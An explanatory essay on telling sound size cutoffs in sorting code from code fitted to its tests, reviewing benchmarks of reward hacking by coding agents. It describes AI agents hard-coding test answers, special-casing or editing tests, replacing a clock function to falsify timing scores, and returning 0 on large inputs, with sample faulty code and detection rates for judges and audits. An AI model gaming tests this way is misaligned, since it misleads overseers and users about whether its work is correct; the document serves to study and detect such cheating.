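*Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Klauser, 2022) went into the library on 8 April 2022, with changes to the tests. Later LLVM source has the same structure. The routine for five elements uses three ordinary compare-and-swaps and three shortened steps, each of which puts one element into its place among two already in order.

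In August 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) removed some separately named versions of the routines, so the compiler now picks the branchless ones by element type and comparator. LLVM's developers reverted the change because it seemed to slow down small inputs. They restored it in October because, according to LLVM's note on the restored version, it had also fixed a slowdown on larger inputs. The developers judged the routines by their effect on the whole sort, as O'Dwyer had suggested, and accepted a possible loss on short lists.

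### What a handful of tests leaves open

AlphaDev's exhaustive check worked because people had already limited the task to a few elements. A language model usually has to write the whole function, for inputs of any length, and its tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. Tests can also omit part of what a correct function must do. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case in which GenProg, a system that evolves programs, was given a list to sort and returned an empty one. The test accepted this because it checked only that the output was in order, not that it contained the same elements as the input.

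Test-fitting can depend on size in at least three ways. In the crudest, the program stores an answer for each tested length. If the tests contain one list of three elements and one of five, this function passes:

```
def sort(a):
    if len(a) == 3:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if len(a) == 5:
        return [2, 4, 4, 7, 9]
    return a
```

A function fitted to its tests can have a separate case for each length, like AlphaDev's routines, but never compare elements. If it was fitted to one list of three, it would fail on a second with different values. Tests with several lists of each length make this kind of fitting much harder.

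In the second form, the method for small inputs is correct and the one for large inputs is wrong. The function in the first section that sorts up to 20 elements and only partitions longer lists belongs here. Gabor and colleagues print a real example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In outline:

```
def solve(n):
    if n <= LIMIT:
        return brute_force(n)      # tries every possibility
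    else:
        return 0
```

Trying every possibility is correct but slow, and the tests allowed a program six seconds for each case. A correct program that runs out of time on a large input scores no better than one that gives a wrong answer, so returning 0 instead can't lower its score. It can raise the score because, for some problems, 0 is the right answer for most large inputs. If it is right for nine in ten and the suite has five large tests, a program that returns 0 on large inputs passes all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. That program has an advantage over one that tries every possibility, although neither is useful on large inputs.

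In the third form, the function is correct for every length, but its threshold gives good speed only on the lists in a timing benchmark. Suppose the reward measures the time to sort lists of up to 1,000 elements that are already in order. Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 sorted elements, so a threshold of 1,000 would score very well. On 1,000 random elements, the same code makes about 251,000 comparisons, while the quicksort with the tightest loop makes about 11,000. Tests of the output would not reveal the problem, just as they could not reveal the poor minimum run length in Timsort.

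### Measuring test-fitting with problems that have a correct solution

EvilGenie measures how often coding agents cheat when honest work can succeed. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit everything in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases. The agents did not know that the researchers had held back a random 30 per cent of the cases, up to ten per problem, as hidden tests. People reviewed the submissions flagged by the hidden tests, by a check for edited test files, or by other language models acting as judges.

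Nine of the problems had unfair tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 fair problems: correct solutions | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| 145 fair problems: hard-coded test cases | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 145 fair problems: heuristic solutions | 1 | 30 | 0 |
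| 9 unfair problems: hard-coded test cases | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Hard-coding was rare on fair problems (4 of 435 submissions) and much more common on unfair ones (9 of 27). Some of the unfair problems were almost impossible to pass without hard-coding, so the second rate is weak evidence about hard-coding in ordinary work.

A heuristic solution has some structure and works on some or all of the tests, but does not solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues classify the brute-force program that returns 0 as heuristic. They don't count heuristic solutions as reward hacking, because a partial solution may be the best an agent can do, but they do call them misaligned. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions, 24 failed some of the tests the agent could see, three passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and three passed everything. A training reward that required passing every visible test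 would have reinforced six of the 30, and adding the hidden tests would have reduced that to three.

The hidden tests were drawn at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they missed those three. They could catch a program that stored the visible answers, but not one that exploited something common to all the tests. In the first section's example, no list in the tests had more than 20 elements, so hiding a third of the lists would not have exposed the function.

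Code can also fail hidden tests without having been fitted to the visible ones. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but three were honest algorithms that were too slow and one missed an edge case. A slow algorithm can look like size-keyed fitting in the test results because both pass on small inputs and fail on large ones, but the slow algorithm's method is correct at every size.

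The best judges made no errors on fair problems, but the whole data set had only 12 true cases, so Gabor and colleagues could hardly rank those judges. GPT-5 raised a false alarm on only one fair problem, where it flagged a legitimate solution as heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. This error is relevant to cutoffs because a threshold such as 16 is also an adjustable parameter.

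A later version of the paper, from May 2026, adds tests of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup. Reward hacking showed no clear trend over time across all the models. It fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but Gabor and colleagues caution that it may only have moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set.

### Measuring test-fitting with impossible tests

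*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the task description, and tells models to follow the description. A program that passes must then have cheated, so nobody has to judge whether it is honest. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, such as "not prime" for 7. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input.

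They applied this to LiveCodeBench and to SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The rates depended heavily on the prompt, so each one describes a model under particular instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92 per cent with a loose prompt and 1 per cent with a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The strictest prompt reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, only to 33 per cent.

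Zhong and colleagues also classified the methods. Some programs edited the tests, some redefined equality, and some counted calls so that they could return a different result for the same input the second time. Others special-cased the tests, for example by checking for the input 7 and returning the wrong answer the test required. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited them.

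Making the test files read-only stopped the models from editing them but not from special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent.

The two benchmarks give different rates of hard-coding on contest problems. Zhong and colleagues found rates of about 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 in the setup closest to EvilGenie's. Gabor and colleagues found 44 and 33 per cent on their unfair problems, but there were only nine of these. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

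### Reports from developers and evaluators

Developers and outside evaluators have published rates of their own. Gabor and colleagues summarise several, and the definitions differ:

| Source | Model | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Claude Sonnet 4 | Failed hidden tests | 5% |
| Anthropic's system card | Claude Sonnet 4 | Flagged by an automatic classifier | 14% |
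| Anthropic's system card | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Either measure | 1% |
| METR | GPT-5 | Reward hacking in 789 runs | 2.3% |

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic chose coding tasks that invite reward hacking, but did not release them or explain its classifier in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used longer research and software tasks. The reward-hacking rates are therefore hard to compare, and none is for special-casing alone.

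OpenAI has also reported reward hacking by an early version of one of its o-series models. METR found that o3 replaced the function that reads the clock, which falsified a score based on running time. This is cruder than fitting a threshold to a timing benchmark, because the program changes the measurement itself.

*SpecBench* (2026) looks at much larger programs, of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. It attributes reward hacking in these programs to architectural failures, which it calls feature isolation, rather than to tampering with tests. A missing general path is similar in that the tests are intact and the fault is in parts of the program they don't reach. *SpecBench* also cites an experiment called Countdown-Code, in which cheating in 1 per cent of a model's earlier training examples led to severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. That result concerns how the behaviour spreads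 in training, whereas most published rates describe finished models.

### How much of this concerns input size

Very little of this evidence is about size-keyed branches. The clearest case is the brute-force program that returns 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues count it as a heuristic solution, but they don't say how many of the others also depended on input size. The category includes other methods, such as searching only the part of the problem that the tests seem to use. Between 1 and 30 of Claude Code's 145 submissions on fair problems were therefore size-dependent heuristic solutions, which is too wide a range to serve as a rate.

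The figures from Anthropic and METR cover reward hacking in general. ImpossibleBench more directly measures branches written to match specific tests, but its tests contain a wrong or contradictory answer for a particular input. A cutoff at 20 elements with an unfinished general path would not help a program pass them, so the benchmark can't detect that fault. There is also no published rate for thresholds that a model has fitted to a timing benchmark.

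A benchmark could measure the second form by recording the largest input in the visible tests and running each submission on larger inputs. It would need a reference solution to supply the right answers, and a time limit long enough for slow but correct programs to finish, so that they aren't counted as cheating. Neither EvilGenie nor ImpossibleBench separates its results by input size in this way.

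## Telling a sound size cutoff from code fitted to its tests

No published benchmark measures size-keyed faults separately, so a reviewer who finds a cutoff in a model's code has to judge it directly. Sorting libraries offer a standard for this. A cutoff is sound if the routine keeps its contract on every input and the extra branch is worth having. The argument that library cutoffs are sound has five premises:

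1. The branch changes the cost of sorting and not the answer.
2. The general path is correct at every size.
3. The cost depends on size.
4. The threshold rests on measurement.
5. Tests cover both sides of the branch.

Correct output depends only on the premises about the answer and the general path. The premises about size and measurement explain why the branch is worth having, and testing provides evidence for the rest. Depending on which premise it fails, a cutoff may return wrong answers, run slowly or merely lack evidence.

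### Objections to the premises

Whether the branch changes the answer depends on the function's contract, and any function is correct under a narrow enough contract. The function from the first section, which sorts lists of up to 20 elements and only partitions longer ones, would be correct if its contract covered only lists of up to 20. AlphaDev's routines have a similarly limited contract, and nobody objects. But people fixed AlphaDev's task before training began, whereas a limit inferred from the tests afterwards could excuse any fault. The contract must therefore come from the task description or the documentation, not the code under review. If the description leaves a point open, as the old JavaScript standard did with ties, the two sides of the branch may handle it differently.

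In some good libraries, the general path is not correct at every size. In an old version of CPython's sort, the threshold "must be at least 4" for the quicksort to work, according to a comment in the code. The samplesort that replaced this quicksort needed a threshold of at least 7, because it always began by picking at least seven pivots. So the general path only has to be correct from some minimum size upwards, provided the threshold keeps smaller pieces away from it and the minimum follows from how the algorithm works.

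Tests also can't cover every size. Java's Timsort returned correct results until an array of 67 million elements overflowed its stack. The reviewer therefore needs a reason to believe the code works at every length. For quicksort, the reason is that it sorts both sides of every partition, which the faulty function does not do.

Insertion sort's running time also depends on the order of the elements, and some libraries have a branch for this. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, the older libc++ sort tried insertion sort on pieces that might be almost in order and stopped after moving eight elements. On ascending lists it ran 4.5 times as fast as the GNU library's sort. But a size condition limits the running time whatever the order of the elements, and a routine can check the length without comparing any of them. In the faulty function, sorting 21 elements takes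 little longer than sorting 20, so running time doesn't justify stopping at 20.

Many thresholds are calculated instead of measured. CPython's samplesort had a table of 24 list lengths at which it doubled its target number of pieces. The lengths came from a formula, and the first, 43, is the smallest n for which log2(n / ln n) rounds to 4. Another constant, the smallest piece worth partitioning, was 40. It was based on the assumption that a comparison takes about 25 times as long as swapping two pointers. Under that assumption, according to the code comment, changing the constant by a few dozen changes the total time by less than 1 per cent. A calculation from stated assumptions is a reasonable substitute for timing, especially when the exact value has so little effect on speed.

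A measured cutoff can still be fitted to its tests, as when a model is trained on a timing benchmark. The measurements therefore have to be made on inputs like those that callers will use. Timsort's minimum run length of 32 failed this requirement for a while, even though a careful maintainer chose it.

Some libraries have shipped branches that their tests never ran, such as the heapsort fallback for two-element arrays in the GNU C library. Lammich's proofs cover both sides of the cutoff without any tests, so a proof can replace testing as evidence. Without either, a reviewer has little reason to trust a long general path. If a reward-trained model wrote the code, the tests also need to be new, because training or repeated attempts may already have fitted the code to the old ones.

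### Moving the threshold

By lowering the threshold, as in the test build described earlier, a reviewer can often check the general path with the small tests already at hand. Here is a faulty sort whose visible tests all have 10 elements:

```
THRESHOLD = 16

def sort(a):
    if len(a) <= THRESHOLD:
        insertion_sort(a)
    else:
        partition(a)          # one pass; nothing sorts the two sides
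```

Suppose that `partition` uses the first element as its pivot and keeps the elements on each side in their original order. One of the tests is this list:

```
7  2  9  4  10  1  6  3  8  5
```

With the threshold at 16, insertion sort handles the list and the test passes. The lowest legal threshold is 1, because `partition` works on any list of two or more elements and a single element needs no sorting. At that setting, the same test returns:

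```
2  4  1  6  3  5  7  9  10  8
```

Only the 7 is in its final place, so the test fails. A single pass sorts only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten different elements, so one random test would almost certainly expose the fault. An already sorted test list would not, because this partition leaves it unchanged.

The reviewer then raises the threshold to 100 and sorts new lists of up to 100 elements, so that insertion sort handles all of them. The faulty function passes, which confirms that its base case is a real sorting algorithm. This test would catch the opposite fault, a correct quicksort whose base case returns stored answers to the visible tests.

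| | Threshold 16, visible tests | Threshold 1, visible tests | Threshold 100, new lists up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort, then quicksort | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Insertion sort, then one partition | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stored answers, then quicksort | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The reviewer can also compare the results from the two settings without knowing the right answer in advance. If the same list of integers gives different results with the cutoff at 1 and at 100, the code on at least one side of the cutoff is wrong. If the contract leaves the order of ties open, the comparison should ignore the order of tied elements.

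### Where moving the threshold fails

Setting a threshold below its legal minimum can break a sound routine. A threshold of 2 in CPython's old quicksort would send it pieces that its design excludes, so a failure there would not show that the code was fitted to its tests. If no comment gives the minimum, the reviewer has to work it out from the code. Thresholds can also depend on each other. In the samplesort, the smallest piece worth partitioning (40) could not exceed the smallest list that received the full samplesort (100), so a reviewer who lowered the 100 to 7 would have to lower the 40 as well.

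Some base cases can't sort larger inputs. A five-element sorting network compares only positions one to five, so if it receives six elements, it leaves the sixth where it is. This isn't a bug in a routine meant for five elements. Instead of testing it on larger inputs, the reviewer can run it on all 541 possible orderings of five elements, including those with ties.

Lowering the main threshold does not change other size conditions inside the general path, such as libc++'s pivot rule, so each of those also needs a lower threshold or tests on long lists.

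A function can also have a size limit without containing a length threshold that a reviewer could find and change. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Each pass moves an element at most one place to the left, so a version that always makes 20 passes sorts every list of up to 21 elements and fails on many longer ones.

Padding the input avoids this problem. If the reviewer puts 90 larger elements in front of a ten-element test list, the output of a correct sort must begin with the ten original elements in order. The 20-pass bubble sort fails because it can move each of them at most 20 places to the left. The one-pass partition also fails, unless the ten elements were already in order. Padding works without access to the code, but only for tasks where the reviewer knows how the longer answer relates to the shorter one.

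Moving the threshold checks only whether the answers are right. A correct sort with a badly chosen threshold passes at every setting.

### Five hard cases

A sorting function that returns a stored list whenever the input has five elements is wrong for almost every list of five. Storing answers by size is correct only when the size determines the answer. A function that computes n! can store its answers up to n = 12, since each n has exactly one factorial. In sorting, the size determines the order only at lengths zero and one, which is why Rust's sort returns those lists unchanged.

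A second function tries every possibility for up to 20 items and makes a greedy guess for more. Suppose the task is to fill a bag that holds 10 kilograms with the most valuable selection of items. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 7, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 5. A greedy rule that starts with the highest value per kilogram takes the 6-kilogram item, has no room for another, and returns 7. The best selection is the other two, worth 10.

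Exact search has to consider about a million selections for 20 items and about a billion for 30, so size is a good reason to stop searching, but it does not make the greedy answer correct. If the task asks for the best selection, the function breaks its contract above 20 items, though the same code is sound if the contract allows approximate answers above that size. With the threshold lowered to zero, a test with these three items returns 7, which shows that the branch changes the answer. Raising the threshold by more than a few items is impractical because each one doubles the work. A comment saying that the result is approximate doesn't satisfy a task that asks for the best selection, but it saves the reviewer from having to discover the gap.

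Tuning to a benchmark is harder to judge, because it can be harmless. CPython's samplesort checked whether a list was in reverse order, a check described in a source comment as "benchmark-driven silliness". On a long random list the check takes about 1.7 comparisons on average, and the sort returns the right answer with or without it. According to the design notes for CPython's later Timsort, real users appreciated samplesort's special cases for very orderly lists. The previous section's threshold of 1,000, fitted to sorted lists, is worse because it makes sorting random lists of that length many times slower.

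V8's limit of 22 was sound under the JavaScript standard of its time, but it would not be under today's, which requires sorting to be stable. Lowering the limit would probably have made WebKit's two stability tests fail, but that would have shown only that the tests were stricter than the standard. In WebKit's *Sorting array with objects using a custom function returns strange result* (2012), a user complains that a sort worked for up to 10 objects and went wrong for more. A caller who expected stability would describe the effect of V8's later limit of 10 in the same way, but so might a caller with a faulty comparator.

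In the last case, a model writes a correct merge sort that switches to insertion sort at 16 elements, and nobody has measured whether the switch saves time. The sort gives the right answer at every threshold, so no test result depends on the number and the code is not fitted to its tests. The reviewer can time the sort with and without the switch, on the kinds of element that callers will use. If there is no measurable difference, deleting the switch leaves one algorithm to test instead of two.

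### Whether the author's reasons matter

On one view, a reviewer should judge the code alone. Two identical functions behave identically whoever wrote them, and only their behaviour affects callers. A programmer's reasons are also hard to establish. The record of V8's change in 2010 does not show whether anyone had the stability tests in mind, and it would make no difference to a user if they had. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same position in its instructions to a language model that audits other models' code. Signs of intent in the transcript count as "supporting only, never primary" evidence, and a suspected fault cannot be rated high severity without a test that demonstrates it.

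The other view is that a reviewer should also consider how the code was produced, because that is evidence about the unchecked parts. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cutoffs from one source have a correct general path, and 60 per cent of those from another. If all the tests are small, sound and faulty functions pass equally often, so passing doesn't change either percentage. A reviewer with limited time should spend more of it on code from the second source. A model rewarded only for passing small tests is more likely to resemble that source.

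The disagreement matters in practice only when the check is incomplete. If a five-element routine has passed all 541 orders, it doesn't matter that AlphaDev found it by searching for a high reward. For a general path several hundred lines long, knowing how the code was produced helps a reviewer decide how closely to check it, but it doesn't change whether the code is correct. The author's own account isn't reliable by itself either, since a model can write "insertion sort is faster here" above any cutoff.

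Judging the model, unlike judging its code, requires asking why it wrote the code. An honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut may produce the same faulty line, but they suggest different things about what the model will write next. The reason also matters in training, because a reward strengthens whatever method produced the code. If a model takes its threshold from the visible tests and happens to write a correct general path, rewarding the result also reinforces the habit of taking thresholds from tests.

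### Hidden tests at larger sizes

Graders who can't read every submission often rely on hidden tests. Larger inputs are an obvious way to catch faults that appear only at certain input sizes, but they may also reject correct but slow programs. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on programming-contest problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote ten test inputs directly, which were typically small. It then wrote programs to generate larger random inputs, and others to generate inputs meant to defeat specific weak solutions, such as one that tries every possibility. Solutions by human contestants supplied the expected outputs, and the researchers kept a set of tests only if two of these solutions agreed on more than 90 per cent of the inputs.

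For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the results averaged over four levels of difficulty were:

| Tests | Share of passing programs that were correct | Share of correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| With random inputs from generators | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| With inputs meant to defeat weak solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% |

When the tests used only small inputs, more than half of the programs that passed were wrong. Adding larger tests removed many of these, but a fifth of the programs that passed the full set were still wrong. The full set also rejected about 8 per cent of correct programs. Nearly all of those had already failed on the small inputs, and the larger tests added only 0.6 percentage points.

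A large test input doesn't always expose a slow program. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is quick on random trees because they are usually shallow, but takes about 5 billion steps on a single chain of 100,000 nodes. Similarly, sorting a long random list doesn't reveal a missing heapsort fallback.

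These tests also reject correct methods that exceed the time limit. Among the incorrect programs by the three models in the study, 30 per cent failed for this reason, compared with 14.9 per cent of the incorrect programs by people. A grader checking whether a submission was fitted to its tests therefore has to record time-outs and wrong answers separately. A correct brute-force program times out on a large input, while a program that returns 0 above its cutoff finishes at once with the wrong answer.

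He and colleagues also used the tests as a reward, training copies of one model on about 5,000 problems and changing only the tests. On 105 other problems, the original model solved 59 at least once in ten attempts. The copy trained with an older set of tests solved 60, and the one trained with the new tests solved 68. These results measure ability, not cheating, but they suggest that weak tests make training less effective.

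### Changing the input without changing the task

Some graders change the task in a way that should not affect a genuine solution. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them. A genuine rule might be that eastbound trains carry a red car. A shortcut lists the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a checker that looks only at the given trains. The researchers therefore checked each answer on the original trains and again after renaming them, because a genuine rule still works after the renaming and a list of names fails.

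Models trained on automatically checked rewards, such as GPT-5, produced shortcuts, while the models without such training produced none. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, such as that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars. In a training experiment, Helff and colleagues rewarded one copy of a model for passing the original check and another for passing the renamed one. The first learned to take shortcuts, and the second showed almost no gap between the two checks. These results all come from one kind of logic puzzle, so they may not carry over to code.

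In sorting, the equivalent of renaming is to change the values but keep their relative order, for example replacing 7, 2, 9 with 70, 20, 90. This exposes stored answers, but it can't expose faults that occur only at certain lengths, because the list stays the same length. To find those, the grader has to pad the list.

### Auditing each submission

Yao and colleagues have an agent based on GPT-5.5 examine each program that passed its benchmark. The agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and looks for code that the official tests never run. For the sort that only partitions lists of more than 20 elements, this would find the faulty line. The agent also looks for conditions that check for the exact inputs in the tests, including "specific lengths", followed by a general method that is wrong. When it suspects such a condition, it changes the input slightly and runs the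 program again.

Another of its checks compares the constants in the code with those in the tests. The comparison could miss a threshold of 20, because a test file can contain a list of 20 elements without containing the number 20.

To avoid false alarms, the benchmark's reference solution must pass each new test, and a second agent rejects tests that require something the task description does not. The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, or 34.4 per cent, across five software benchmarks. The share ranged from 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 per cent on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 submissions had passed. The rejected submissions include ordinary oversights as well as reward hacking, and the totals do not show how many depended on input size.

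A cheaper version audits a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72 per cent of the faulty submissions found by the full audit, for 15 per cent of the cost. But the full audit confirmed only 49 per cent of the cheaper version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, where a test may reject a program based on a reasonable reading. As a training reward, the cheaper version could penalise many legitimate programs.

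### Model judges and instructions

A language model can also read the code and judge it, but how it judges a cutoff depends on the wording of the question. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) asks its judge whether the code "works in general", and its examples of cheating include a chain of conditions that hard-codes the tests. A sound cutoff meets that standard. The prompt used by Gabor and colleagues is less clear, because it lists detecting test patterns and returning stored answers as a heuristic that "may be valid optimization".

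Their judges received the problem and the solution but not the test cases, so they couldn't notice when a threshold equalled the length of the longest test and had to find the fault in the general path. Across all their problems, GPT-5 raised false alarms on 1 per cent of legitimate submissions and missed 16.7 per cent of the real cases. On longer tasks, METR reported the same miss rate and 4.6 per cent false alarms. Besides the solution with an adjustable parameter, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two programs that computed the right answer and then printed it with the number of decimals that the tests expected. Those programs contained values fitted to the tests, but the values affected only the formatting.

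Judges may also do worse on code from some models than from others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each judge's alarm level so that it flagged 2 per cent of legitimate passes. On contest problems with impossible tests, and without seeing the coding model's reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86 per cent of the cheating runs by one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but only 61 per cent of those by models with additional training in following rules or values. The alarm level was based on 187 legitimate runs, about four of which were flagged, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be higher or lower. None of these runs tested size-keyed code.

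Instructions are a simpler measure, and in ImpossibleBench a strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks. But a ban on special cases for small inputs would also forbid every cutoff in the sorting libraries. A better instruction would require the function to be correct at every length the task allows, and let the model add a cutoff if it reports how it chose the threshold.

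*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes that reward designers test the grader before training, and warns that a grader which runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not do the task. For cutoffs, the designer could submit a correct hybrid sort and the sort that partitions only once on inputs above 16 elements. If both earn full marks, the test inputs are too short to reach the general path. If the correct sort loses marks, the grader is penalising legitimate cutoffs.
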